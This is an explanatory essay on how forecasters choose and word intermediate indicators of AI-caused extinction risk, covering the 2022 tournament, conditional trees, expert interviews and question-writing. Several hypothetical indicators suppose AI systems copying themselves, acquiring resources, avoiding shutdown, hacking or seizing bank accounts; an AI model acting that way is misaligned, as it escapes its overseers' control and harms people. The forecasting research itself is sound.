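# Choosing Intermediate Indicators for Forecasts of Extinction Risk

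## Why extinction forecasts need earlier events to watch

Forecasting research studies how well people can assign probabilities to future events, usually by running forecasting tournaments. Organisers write questions with fixed criteria and closing dates, and participants answer with probabilities. After the closing date, organisers score the answers with a formula that favours probabilities closest to the outcome. Scores over many questions distinguish accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Philip Tetlock of the University of Pennsylvania used such tournaments to identify *superforecasters*, generalists with an unusually accurate record on short-range questions, such as who will win a foreign election or what the price of gold will be.

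Some of the same researchers have since turned to the question of how likely humanity is to go extinct by 2100. The method suits this question badly because the answers, though easy to collect, can't be scored in time to help anyone. The researchers therefore look for earlier events, due within years or a few decades, whose outcome should change the estimate.

### The 2022 tournament

Much of this work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock runs with Josh Rosenberg and the economist Ezra Karger. Its first large project was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and biological risk. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger recalled that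 before the tournament people mostly cited the personal estimates of one philosopher, Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*. Nobody had asked a large group the same carefully worded questions about all the main risks.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. The organisers then merged the teams, and finally each team looked at the forecasts of the others. At every stage participants could revise their forecasts, and they had to write down their reasons. Everyone answered the questions about extinction, and each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

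In this tournament, "extinction" meant that the world's population fell below 5,000. A nuclear war or a pandemic could kill billions without meeting that threshold if enough people survived in bunkers or on remote islands. Separate questions covered "catastrophe", the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

The median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, published in July 2023. For catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%. The gap was widest on AI. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI and the median superforecaster 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds after months of debate, though they were offered money for persuading others.

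The two groups did agree on the risk of extinction from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid strike, which both put at about 0.004%. Karger reasonably concludes that experts do not inflate every small number. The groups agree where a long physical record supplies a base rate, but disagree about events that have no precedent.

### Why nobody can score the answer

Waiting to see whether AI causes extinction would do little to show which group was right. If extinction comes, nobody will be left to collect a prize or learn from the result. If it does not come, the result is very weak evidence, a point that Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* makes about forecasts of 3% and 0.4%. Those forecasts imply survival probabilities of 97% and 99.6%, so an observer in 2100 who began with no preference between the two forecasters and found humanity alive would favour the more optimistic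 one by 50.7% to 49.3%.

Ordinary forecasting tournaments can check probabilities by pooling many questions. If a forecaster gives a 3% chance to each of a thousand different events, about thirty should happen, and a count of two or two hundred would show that the forecasts were wrong. Extinction can happen only once, so the probability assigned to it can't be checked this way.

The lack of feedback also makes it harder for forecasters to improve, because they learn by finding out where they went wrong. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) treats rapid feedback as a precondition of learning and cites earlier work by Tetlock suggesting that people rely more on theory when their forecasts won't be checked for a long time. Without feedback, even crude faults can persist. A reader commenting on the 2023 announcement pointed to a result in the institute's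 survey of the public, where asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, and expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants. It may well be, but there is no outcome that could show which format produces more accurate estimates.

As a partial remedy, the tournament used *reciprocal scoring* for questions about years after 2030, rewarding people for predicting what other experts and superforecasters would say. The scores are available immediately, which gives participants a reason to think hard, but they measure agreement, which can rest on a shared mistake. Superforecasters scored higher than experts in 2022 because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' answers. Hadshar notes that this may only reflect their belonging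 to a small community whose members have talked to one another for years.

### What an earlier event can stand in for

Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance in choosing forecasting questions. Questions about the next two years resolve cleanly but may have little to do with extinction. Asking about extinction directly solves that problem, but the answer comes too late. They favour finding short-range questions that carry some information about the long-range one.

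*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with climate change. Its *ultimate question*, usually written U, is the distant outcome that forecasters want to know about. In this example, U is whether more than 2 billion people will die or be displaced because of climate change by 2100. The average global temperature in 2040 will be known sixty years sooner. U also depends partly on how far the world warms after 2040 and how well people adapt, but a forecaster who knew the 2040 temperature could estimate U better than one who did not. The temperature becomes an *indicator*, written c, when it is put as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the 2040 average exceeds a stated figure. An indicator is an earlier event whose outcome would change the forecast of U.

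Conditional probability can show how much an indicator would change a forecast. McCaslin and colleagues use the example of vaccination, with made-up multipliers; the other numbers here are also invented. Let U be the question of whether a person will catch an infection this winter, and let the starting forecast be 10%. Learning that the person is vaccinated, which we call c, halves the forecast to 5%. That 5% is a *conditional forecast*, P(U|c), the probability a forecaster would give U on learning that c had occurred. Dividing it by the starting forecast gives the *relative risk*, here 0.5. An indicator that made infection more likely would have a relative risk above 1, and one with no bearing on it would have a relative risk of 1.

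The opposite answer moves the forecast too. If half of such people are vaccinated, the unvaccinated must stand at 15%, because the two possibilities have to average back to where the forecaster began:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

10% = 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 15%

A second indicator can follow the first. If the vaccinated person then turns out to have been near someone infectious, the forecast rises by a factor of 3.5, from 5% to 17.5%. A *conditional tree* is a simple diagram that shows indicators like these in date order, with the probability of each branch and the forecast of U at the end of each path. In this example, vaccination is the first fork, exposure is the second, and each path ends with a forecast of infection. The tree is a simplified Bayesian network, and McCaslin and colleagues report that the people they interviewed learned the basics in about ten minutes. The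 links in a tree need not be causal, so a symptom can be as good an indicator as a cause.

A survey held after the 2022 tournament closed produced a few conditional forecasts. The superforecasters who answered had put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at a median of 0.225%. When asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can cheaply replace human labour in all kinds of work) had arrived by 2070, they gave 1%. The experts went from 2% to 6%. These figures imply relative risks of about 4.4 for the superforecasters and 3 for the experts, but some of the apparent increase may come from a change in wording. The follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, referred to "human extinction" without naming AI as the cause, and superforecasters as a whole had already given 1% to extinction from all causes together.

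Even a well-worded indicator tests only the forecast of the indicator itself. If artificial general intelligence arrives in 2035, those who thought it likely will deserve some credit, but the 1% and 6% probabilities that people gave for extinction *given* its arrival will remain untested. An indicator lets us check part of a remote question sooner, but its link to extinction is still a matter of judgement. We can't safely assume that people who forecast indicators well will also judge that link well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between short-run accuracy and views on long-run risk in the questions that have resolved so far.

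The choice of indicators therefore matters a great deal, but in 2022 it was fairly casual. Experts had commented on the tournament's draft questions, and McCaslin and colleagues think the comments improved them, but nobody had measured which questions would be most informative about extinction. *Conditional Trees* was an attempt to measure this for AI.

### A claim about policy relevance

One argument for taking this trouble is that indicators could help governments. McCaslin and colleagues argue that if an outcome bears strongly on present policy, and experts identify earlier events that would make it more or less likely, those events must also be relevant to policy, "in proportion to the strength of their relationship with the outcome" and to the likelihood of observing them.

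This claim ties an event's relevance to a decision to its strength of link and its likelihood. That is a stronger claim than it may look, because it is easy to find events that have any two of these properties without the third. A forecaster can supply numbers for strength of link and likelihood, which the study goes on to combine in a single score. Relevance to a decision depends on someone's options and on what would make that person choose differently.

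An event can matter to decisions and be strongly linked to extinction but still be very unlikely. In the institute's 2023 project on disagreement about AI, one question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Such a finding would give developers and regulators something specific to act on. According to Karger, it would have raised the sceptical participants' forecast of AI catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, a relative risk of 10, but they gave it only about a 1% chance. By the averaging rule above, the absence of such a finding would lower their forecast only from 0.1% to about 0.09%, so a sceptic should expect to learn almost nothing from this indicator.

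Other events are fairly likely and matter to decisions but have little connection to extinction. Karger and colleagues give the example of naval skirmishes in the South China Sea that kill a few people, which they give a probability between 1% and 10%. Foreign ministries and navies would have to respond within hours, but the long-run risk of extinction would barely change. They contrast this with a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would transform the risk but has, they suggest, a probability of less than 1 in 100,000. Ranking events by the strength of their link to extinction would therefore place the skirmishes near the bottom, however much they mattered to policymakers.

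The claim is harder to defend when an event is strongly linked to extinction and reasonably likely to happen, but would change no decision. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) quotes a sceptical participant in the 2023 project who saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, since both were "too damn high". A minister might think the same way about extinction and put the risk at 5%. If an indicator with a one-in-five chance of occurring does occur, the minister's forecast rises to 20%; if it does not, the forecast falls to 1.25%. That would be a superb indicator by the standards of this field, with a relative risk of 4 and a respectable likelihood, but the minister would do the same thing whether or not it occurred.

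Such a minister may be unusual, and perhaps most governments would spend more against a 20% risk than against a 1.25% one. But a forecaster's probabilities for c and U contain no information about how governments respond to risk.

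## Drawing candidate indicators out of experts

Any ranking of indicators depends on the list of events that goes into it. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin and colleagues built their list by interviewing people who think about AI risk. In interviews of about an hour each, they asked what could happen over the next few decades that would change the person's estimate of extinction risk. They also published their script, with notes on its faults, so readers can see how the questions shaped the answers.

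### The interviewees

The team interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. It found the experts by snowball sampling, starting with its funders' recommendations and its own networks, then using those contacts to find others. Thirteen of the experts worked directly on AI risk, in technical safety or governance. Most of the others came from related fields such as machine learning and had spoken publicly about the risk.

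The researchers looked for people who expected AI to transform the world within thirty years and people who expected it later, and hoped each group would include some who put the risk of extinction above 10% and some who put it below. But 13 of the 21 experts gave more than 10%, and only one gave less than 1%, although the median expert in the 2022 tournament had said 3%. To compensate, the team added the three superforecasters, who all gave less than 10% and had been unusually active in the tournament.

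McCaslin and colleagues say that a test of the method did not need a representative sample. That seems partly right, because one person with an odd idea may supply the best indicator on the list. But a missing point of view can also mean missing candidates, and three interviews are a small sample of what would alarm someone who is not already alarmed. The list does reflect the community it came from, since 15 of the 21 experts named events to do with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

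### The hour, step by step

The interviewers began each interview with about five minutes of explanation, using a drawing of a conditional tree. They told each interviewee that anyone whose interview led to one of the project's "highest value" questions would win $1,000. They did not have time to explain what "highest value" meant.

The interviewer next asked for a starting estimate of U, the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, without asking for reasons. The threshold for extinction was 5,000 survivors, as in the tournament. Most participants had thought at length about the danger but less about a precise figure for that date, and many hesitated. According to the script, interviewers should call the number provisional but press for a single figure. (One participant would say only that it was more than 0.1% and less than 50%.) They should also refuse conditional answers, such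 as "disaster is very probable if we do nothing from now on". Every later number in the interview is compared with this one, so a hidden assumption would distort all the comparisons.

The interviewer and expert then talked generally for a few minutes about what might raise or lower the risk. This warmed the expert up and gave the interviewer topics to return to if they ran out of ideas.

The main part of the interview started with a date, usually 2030. For five or ten minutes, the expert suggested events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by then and would raise the estimate of extinction risk a lot. The interviewer read the suggestions back and asked which was best. The expert could join several with "and" or "or", as long as the result was still a yes-or-no question. The expert then added whatever detail they could and gave their conditional forecast, P(U|c). The interviewer added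 the event and the new number to a diagram they could both see.

They then did the same for a second date and a third, so that the finished tree traced one path of increasingly strong warning signs. The events were still rough ideas. For example, one expert imagined AI locking many people out of some important part of administrative life, followed by a weak official response. Interviewers did not ask for exact criteria, because experts have no special skill at writing them and the hour-long interview left little time.

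On average, the events the experts chose multiplied their starting estimates by 1.89, and the middle half of the multipliers lay between 1.3 and 2. With the average multiplier, a starting estimate of 10% would rise to about 19%. Several experts said that moving from date to date made them think about the subject in a new way.

### Dates, direction and causes

The team first fixed the dates at 2030, 2050 and 2070, to match questions in the 2022 tournament. This worked badly for experts who expected transformative AI soon. If you think the decisive period will be over by 2040, an event in 2070 comes too late to be a warning. The early interviews produced less useful material for this reason, so the interviewers began letting experts propose their own dates. Most still started with similar dates, and 24 of the 29 first events were dated 2030 or 2032. Events with different dates are harder to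 compare, because an event has more time to happen by 2040 than by 2030. McCaslin and colleagues recommend finding out a field's usual timescale beforehand and letting experts choose their own dates only where the field has no common view.

By default, the interviewers asked for events that would raise the risk. They switched to events that would lower it when an expert started with a very high estimate or reached one quickly. They admit that they had no very principled reason for either choice, but there is an arithmetic reason for the switch. An expert who starts at 60% can't go up by more than a factor of 1.67, because probabilities stop at 100%, but can go down much further. For an expert at 0.1%, good news can lower the estimate by at most 0.1 percentage points. Still, asking mainly about rising risk produces a list of warning signs. The absence of a warning sign is informative too,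 but someone who has been thinking about disasters will not come up with the same events as someone who has been thinking about successes. The experts did suggest a few successes, such as a great advance in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside an AI model) by 2027.

Another choice was to work forward from the present. The expert starts in a familiar world, where it is easier to judge what is likely, and each event builds on the one before. But the interview follows only the branch on which every alarming event occurs. If the first event has a 20% chance, there is an 80% chance that it won't happen, and then the later events may mean something different or nothing at all. A tree with three forks has eight ends, and the interview describes only one. The alternative is to start at extinction and ask what would come shortly before it. That would probably turn up events more closely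 tied to the outcome, but many of them might come too late to be useful or be nearly as improbable as extinction itself. McCaslin and colleagues expect the two directions to give quite different answers, but they do not know which would be better and suggest a trial.

The interviewers also accepted indicators that were not causes, and they did not ask experts whether their indicators were causes. This is sensible for forecasting. One expert's proposed warning sign was that leading researchers would come to think current technology could not explain how the largest models work. Their opinion would not make the models dangerous, but it would be good evidence about them.

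The difficulty comes with events that both provide evidence about the risk and change it. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary of the study, a reader, Will Aldred, asked why experts thought extinction more likely after a "warning shot", a harmful but limited incident. Such an incident would suggest that AI is dangerous, which raises the estimated risk, but it might also frighten governments and companies into acting, which lowers it. The institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast on each question, and that this particular warning shot, about people losing access to money, votes or housing, might not provoke much of a reaction. In the institute's other project, with opposed camps, the worried participants expected incidents that killed many people to lower the risk, mostly for the reason Aldred gave. An interviewer who asks only for the new estimate gets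 one number that combines both effects. A forecaster needs only that number, but an official deciding how to respond to the incident would also want to know how much it depends on the response.

### The 10% rule and the drift towards drama

The requirement that an event be at least 10% likely, in the expert's own judgement, was there to keep out events that would settle the matter but will almost certainly never happen. It also limits how informative the occurrence of an event can be. The worlds in which c happens and extinction follows are only some of the worlds that end in extinction, so

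P(c) × P(U|c) ≤ P(U),

and the relative risk can't exceed 1 divided by P(c). An event with a 10% chance can raise the forecast tenfold at most. An event with a 50% chance can at most double it.

A footnote loosens the rule by allowing the 10% to be conditional on an earlier event in the tree. In the extreme case, each of three events has a 10% chance given the ones before it, so the whole path has a one in a thousand chance. The third event might be more likely than that because it could also happen in other ways, but the expert has not vouched for a higher probability.

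Even with the rule, experts tended to propose dramatic, improbable events rather than likelier, duller ones. McCaslin and colleagues suspect that their technique encouraged this, and the wording of the script supports their suspicion. Its question is which event would *most* increase the estimate of extinction, with likelihood included only as a minimum. Since the least likely events can produce the largest updates, an expert who takes the question literally will choose events close to the 10% minimum. An unexplained prize for "highest value" may have had the same effect.

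Experts could also make an indicator more dramatic by joining several events with "and". One imagined that by 2030 an AI system with unrestricted internet access would be running the most profitable company on the New York Stock Exchange, that no regulation would govern the alignment of such systems, and that the next company would be far behind. Each added condition makes the event less likely but more informative if it happens. A much less alarming suggestion, and one much easier to imagine happening, was that AI systems would buy more than $1 million of goods and services a year on their own.

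The team considered a higher threshold for two reasons. Experts sometimes think risky events in their own field are more likely than superforecasters do, so an event that an expert puts at 10% may look negligible to the people who later rate it. Experts may also anchor on whatever figure the interviewer mentions, even though the more informative events could have much higher probabilities. In practice, the question writers sometimes made an event more likely afterwards by removing conditions.

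The interviewers' most damaging mistake was never asking for P(c), the probability of the event itself. Without it, they could not tell whether an expert had kept to the 10% rule or how informative an event would be. Suppose an expert's forecast starts at 10% and would rise to 19% if some event occurred. If the event has a 10% chance, the forecast falls only to 9% when it doesn't occur, so the expert will most likely learn very little. If the event has a 50% chance, the forecast falls to 1% when it doesn't occur. The interviewers would have recorded these two events identically. Asking for P(c) would also have let them compare several suggestions during the interview, before the expert settled on one. McCaslin and colleagues regret the omission, and the script they published for others includes the question.

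The interviews also had smaller problems. Experts would happily give only about an hour, which was too short for the plan, so interviewers often had to drop parts. The collection contains 29 events for a first date and only 18 for a third. The team stopped asking people to rank one another's events because it took too long. A few interviewees, mostly older professors, would not keep to the format, and their ideas were sometimes impossible to turn into questions. McCaslin and colleagues advise anyone repeating the exercise to say little about the mechanics of trees, leave silences for the expert to fill, and complete the notes within an hour after the interview. They would also ask for fewer events and develop only one or two questions from each person.

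### Platforms, opposed camps and scenarios

All this work would be hard to justify if good candidates were already available. Public forecasting platforms have hundreds of questions about AI, with resolution criteria and forecasts. The team collected 265 that were due to resolve in 2027 or later, nearly all from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, and selected those with the most forecasters. It limited how many questions came from well-known writers, because their followers inflate the number of forecasters.

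A question's popularity is a poor guide to how informative it is about extinction, because people mostly forecast on questions that interest them for their own sake. In July 2024, one of the top five questions on Metaculus was how many digital people there would be five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Platform questions also focus more on progress and investment in AI, which accounted for almost half of the topic labels the team gave them, compared with 36% for the interview questions. Harm done by AI accounted for 7% of the labels for platform questions and 20% for interview questions.

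McCaslin then compared 31 alignment ideas from the interviews with the platform questions and found that two had a close counterpart, twelve had a partial one, and seventeen were mostly or wholly new. This is suggestive at best, because McCaslin rated the ideas alone and had conducted 11 of the interviews. Better evidence came later, when superforecasters rated most of the interview questions they were shown as more informative than the popular ones.

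Indicators can also come from people who disagree. The institute's 2023 project asked sceptics and worried experts to look together for the questions behind their dispute. In the interviews, by contrast, each event came from one person, and nobody with the opposite view was there to say that it wouldn't change their mind.

Candidates can also come from scenarios. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock proposed in *Foreign Affairs* that planners first imagine several futures and then write a cluster of short-range questions whose answers would show early on which future was coming. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a method that grew partly out of this idea. Analysts start with a broad strategic issue and list the drivers that influence it, splitting them further where necessary. For each driver they choose signals, which are specific events or figures that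 show which way the driver is moving, and forecasters answer questions about these signals. The analysts then combine the answers in a report, a dashboard or an index.

This approach avoids some of the interview's faults. It starts from several futures, including good ones, and doesn't ask for the single most shocking event, so dull signals have a fair chance of being included. But the method, as the initiative describes it, has no step for estimating how far a signal should move the forecast of the main issue. Analysts use their judgement to connect the signals to the issue, and draw the connection as a line on a chart. If a cluster contained twenty signals about AI, the chart wouldn't show which three to watch. Conditional forecasts could supply the missing estimates, and there is no obvious reason not to ask for them once the cluster exists.

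### Candidates from language models

McCaslin and colleagues suggested in 2024 that language models might make it cheaper to elicit indicators from experts. Several automated pipelines now write forecasting questions in bulk, though most have another purpose.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe a system that generates questions for testing AI forecasters. It used language models with web access to draft 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other models then checked whether each question was demanding and clearly worded, and whether another model could determine the answer. A final step removed duplicates, leaving 1,499 questions. A human check of 100 of them suggested that about 4% were unusable, compared with roughly 8% on Metaculus. The quality control is impressive, but none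 of the filters concerns a distant outcome, and every question was due by the end of 2025. The pipeline in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) is even less suited to finding indicators of extinction risk, because it writes questions from news articles that already contain a definite answer and avoids yes-or-no questions.

The pipeline in Hillebrandt's *Paper-to-Forecast* (2026) starts from research papers on subjects such as biosecurity and AI governance, and it cut more than 300 draft questions to 16. The first filter favours questions with an uncertain outcome, public data and some difficulty. A language model then scores each remaining question out of 100 on six criteria, including how neglected it is and how soon it will resolve. Importance, which Hillebrandt defines as "decision-relevance", carries a quarter of the total weight. The interview script had no question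 about decisions. Hillebrandt's pipeline scores decision-relevance directly and separately from likelihood, although a model's score out of 100 is a rough measure. The pipeline has no ultimate question, and no person or model estimates how the outcome of any of the 16 would change a forecast of a later event.

One system does measure that. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, gave eight language models 293 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and asked each model for one indicator per question that would resolve within a window of about 30 days. They scored an indicator by how far the market price moved between the day before it resolved and the day after. One question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre in October 2025 would be returned by the end of the year. Five models proposed the arrest of a suspect, among other wordings. When French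 police arrested two people, the price rose from about 24% to 43%, and those indicators scored 0.135 bits. (Learning the answer to an even-odds question is worth one bit.)

Most indicators did far worse. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a randomly chosen hour and 0.129 for the best hour picked with hindsight. Only three of the eight models clearly beat random timing. Newer models may well do better, since scores closely tracked general capability, but they could not be tested because they might have learned the outcomes in training.

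The low scores may be partly an artefact of the scoring method. The instructions warned the models against events with a probability near 0 or 1, and 64.2% of their indicators resolved No because the event had not happened by the deadline. That rate does not show the experts' taste for improbable events, since it is reasonable to ask about an event that fails to happen two times in three. But traders usually give up on such an event gradually, so the price barely moves on the last day, and the score misses most of what traders learned from the event not happening.

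The larger limitation is that these ultimate questions were all near-term, settled by March 2026. Dai and colleagues also needed a busy market for each question, and no such market can exist for extinction, because a winning bet on it would never pay out. So the one pipeline that measures information does so only for outcomes that are months away. For extinction, we would still have to ask forecasters how they think an event would change their estimates.

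There is also some reason to distrust advance answers to that question. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked language models which points would decide their forecasts of 59 college basketball games and 15 events on Metaculus. They then had models make each forecast many times and looked for the factual premises on which the attempts disagreed. The points the models named in advance matched the real points of disagreement less often than a random shuffle would have. For one game, a model named free throws as a possible deciding factor, but its forecasts split over whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. In the Metaculus cases, the poor match might be due to web searches made by the forecasting model but not by the model naming points in advance, but in the basketball games both worked from the same scouting reports.

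People may be better than these models at judging what their own forecasts depend on. McCaslin and colleagues cannot check this yet because their earliest questions have only begun to resolve. Reber and colleagues' method could perhaps be tried on people by comparing written forecasts of extinction to find the premises on which they differ, starting with the reasons participants gave in the 2022 tournament. Not every premise found this way would be usable as an indicator, since a premise about the past, like those 23 turnovers, offers no future event to watch for.

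## Wording an indicator so that its occurrence can be established

The interviews produced ideas that were too vague for anyone to score a forecast about them. For example, "major progress in interpretability by 2030" might mean one prize-winning paper or a full account of how a large model works, so two people who gave it 30% and 80% might not actually disagree. *Operationalization* means rewriting such an idea as a question with criteria for deciding whether the event happened. The question's *resolution* is the official yes-or-no decision under those criteria.

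### Keeping the idea while making it answerable

Eight people wrote the questions for *Conditional Trees*. For each idea, one of them took charge and drafted several versions from the interview notes, the others commented, and whoever had conducted the interview had the final say. McCaslin and colleagues wanted each question to keep as much of the expert's intention as possible and be easy to resolve. They also wanted it to be informative, so the writers could move thresholds or remove conditions that made a yes or a no nearly certain.

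The writers compared their drafts by how fully and concisely each one captured the expert's idea. They imagined false positives, where the question would resolve yes even though the event the expert had in mind had not happened, and false negatives, where the event had happened but the question would resolve no. They also considered whether anyone could establish the answer in practice, and how much a forecaster would have to keep in mind while answering.

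A wording that does well on one of these criteria often does badly on another. A single number from a statistical office is easy to check and think about, but it rarely matches what the expert meant. Listing every form the event could take gives a closer match but makes the question much longer. The writers couldn't find a good wording for some ideas, and others weren't worth the effort. Fifteen of the published ideas, including one about an economy "getting crazy", have no finished wording. Three of the fifteen were left unfinished because they were too similar to others.

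Even a finished question can differ greatly from the idea behind it. One expert's sign was a doubling of the economic growth rate because of AI, which would mean growth of about 4% a year in a rich country that normally grows by about 2%. The finished question requires output in the United States or the European Union to exceed its previous record by 15% in one year, and software and information services to pass 15% of American GDP, from about 3% in 2020. Growth could quadruple without meeting those criteria. Another expert imagined the election of an American president with extreme conspiracy beliefs. The resulting question would also resolve yes if public trust in any two of journalism, government and science fell below 10%, whoever was president.

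### A worked example: administrative disempowerment

The study labels its questions with a code for the interviewee and the last two digits of the year. Question CX30 began as a scenario that one expert had imagined, an AI lockout from administrative life with a weak official response. The writers turned this scenario into five alternatives, any one of which is enough to resolve the question as yes.

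| Domain | What AI systems must do in one country | For how long | Precedent given in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Keep at least 1% of the population from a non-trivial part of their money, or domestic holders from assets worth 0.5% of GDP | A year | British banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/2020; Chinese banks froze over $5 billion in 2022 |
| Voting | Keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens of a liberal democracy out of a national election | One election | About 2.5% of voting-age Americans can't vote because of a felony |
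| Movement | Restrict the travel of more than 3% of residents | Three months | The US No Fly List had 81,000 people in 2016 |
| Internet | Restrict access to all or part of the internet for more than 10% of the population | Three months | None |
| Housing and work | Legally restrict more than 5% of citizens from some type or area of housing or employment | A year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

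Some thresholds are much more extreme than others relative to their precedents. The voting threshold is twice its precedent, and the threshold for housing and work is 25 times its precedent. The movement threshold would be nearly ten million people in the United States, more than a hundred times the size of the No Fly List. Since meeting any one alternative is enough, most of the question's probability probably comes from the easiest one to meet.

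That may well be the internet alternative, which could produce a false positive. Suppose a country used automated age checks to keep children off social networks. Children could easily make up more than a tenth of its population, and social networks are part of the internet. The criteria exclude parts that are illegal at the time of the restriction, but it isn't clear whether that exclusion covers a site that is legal for adults and closed to children. The question might therefore resolve yes, although few people would consider an age check a warning of extinction. A false negative is also possible. If an AI system wrongly cancelled the welfare payments or medical cover of a tenth of a country's population, the question might still resolve no, because neither is on the list.

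The requirement that AI systems be "responsible" for the restriction has no numerical threshold and is the most likely to cause a dispute. If a bank's software recommends freezing an account and a clerk approves it within seconds, the criteria don't settle whether AI froze the account.

The writers also left the inadequate response out of the question. Including it would have made a yes less likely and would have required someone to judge adequacy. But the expert had imagined a society that suffers the harm and does little about it, which implies a higher risk of extinction than the harm alone. A forecaster reading the finished question must also consider societies that react strongly. The expert's conditional forecast therefore doesn't apply to the finished question, and the study was right to collect new forecasts for it.

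CX30 is also hard to forecast, because forecasters must consider five kinds of restriction in every country in the world. In the study's first screening survey, they had about a minute for each question. A cluster of simple questions, like those the RAND Forecasting Initiative recommends, would let them judge voting and bank accounts separately and show which restriction contributed most to the total, but each question would need its own conditional forecast.

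### Who or what settles the answer

The simplest questions rely on public statistics. One expert's sign for 2070 was that world output would grow by more than 70% over three years, according to the World Bank or a similar source. That needed almost no rewriting, and it can be resolved without anyone's judgement. Other statistics are less reliable. VL30 resolves yes if revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, at least doubles over every two-year period from 2023 to 2030, according to any one of four market research firms. Each firm decides for itself what counts as deep-learning revenue, and one firm's estimate is enough for a yes even if the other three disagree. Another question uses the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which includes only machines whose owners submit results, so the largest AI data centre in the world could be missing from it.

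An expert panel can judge things that no statistic measures. CQ30 started from the idea that by 2030 it would be physically possible to create a virus capable of causing extinction, and that small groups could get the technology. Testing this by experiment would be dangerous, so the finished question relies on a panel of virologists and synthetic biologists. It resolves yes if at least 60% of them agree that such a pathogen is possible, or will probably be possible within 70 years, and at least 30% agree that it could probably be made for less than $5 million in that time. This can be resolved safely, but the question is now about expert opinion, and it covers technology that may not exist until about 2100. The forecaster also has to guess who will be on the panel. Panels drawn from particular organisations have a further weakness, because an organisation may close before the question resolves.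 One question for 2030 relies on a survey about the work of six named alignment groups, including the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024.

MD30 relies on one person's judgment. The expert's sign was the development of "advanced, planning, strategically-aware" AI, a category defined by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Roughly, it covers systems that beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power would involve. The question resolves yes if Carlsmith says by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that such a system exists, with a panel as a fallback. The question closely matches the expert's sign, since Carlsmith wrote the definition, and it is quick to read. But a forecaster must predict Carlsmith's judgment as well as progress in AI. A cautious judge might stay at 85% for years after most people would have said yes,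 or might have a conflict of interest after taking a job with a company whose models are in dispute. Other questions depend on whether a named researcher thinks progress has gone better than expected, which is hard to settle unless someone wrote down the expectation beforehand.

STQ247, one of the study's comparison questions from Metaculus, depends on a test that may never take place. Three interviewers would give the same exam to a machine and to three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science. Everyone would have two hours and full internet access, and a disinterested third party would mark the answers blind. If the machine outscored at least two of the students before 2040, the question would resolve as yes. If nobody held such a test, it would resolve as "ambiguous". Forecasters are instructed to assume that someone will hold the test, but no organisation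 has to. If machines became plainly better than graduate students, people might see little point in holding it, and the question could then resolve as ambiguous even though the answer was obvious.

Another comparison question, STQ9, also depends on a test, but the organisers have committed to holding it, so a forecaster can expect an answer. The question concerns a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer will pass for human in typed interviews by the end of 2029. Each trial involves 24 hours of interviews under long and somewhat unusual rules, and the Long Now Foundation will declare the winner of the bet.

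### Thresholds, AND and OR

Wording also affects how likely an indicator is and how strongly it is linked to extinction. Several experts suggested deadly AI accidents, and the thresholds in the finished questions range from 100 deaths to more than a million. A higher threshold makes the event less likely but more strongly linked to extinction. In an invented example, a forecaster who puts U at 1% might give an accident a 40% chance and a relative risk of 1.5 if the threshold is 100 deaths, but a 4% chance and a relative risk of 8 if it is a million.

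The stricter threshold also means that more extinctions would occur without this warning. An indicator's *sensitivity*, P(c|U), is the share of worlds ending in U in which the indicator occurs first, and it equals P(c) times the relative risk. Here it falls from 60% for the smaller accident to 32% for the larger one. A stricter threshold for the same event cannot raise sensitivity, because every world that meets the strict version also meets the loose one.

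Adding a condition with AND usually has the same effect as raising a threshold. CX50, from the same expert as CX30, requires AI systems to kill more than a million people within a year. A panel must also find that nobody in nominal control intended the deaths, and within two years a panel must find that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar incident over the next three years by less than 10%. Each condition removes some of the less worrying ways the event could happen, such as a war in which a government deliberately used AI weapons.

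But an added condition can also weaken or reverse an indicator's link to extinction risk. ZA50 resolves yes if a developer tries to disable or destroy one of its own AI systems that cost at least $5 million, after the system has shown one of several kinds of power-seeking behaviour, such as hacking or taking over a bank account. The power-seeking is bad news, but the attempt to shut the system down is partly good news, because a developer that left it running would be more dangerous. ZA50 would resolve no in that case.

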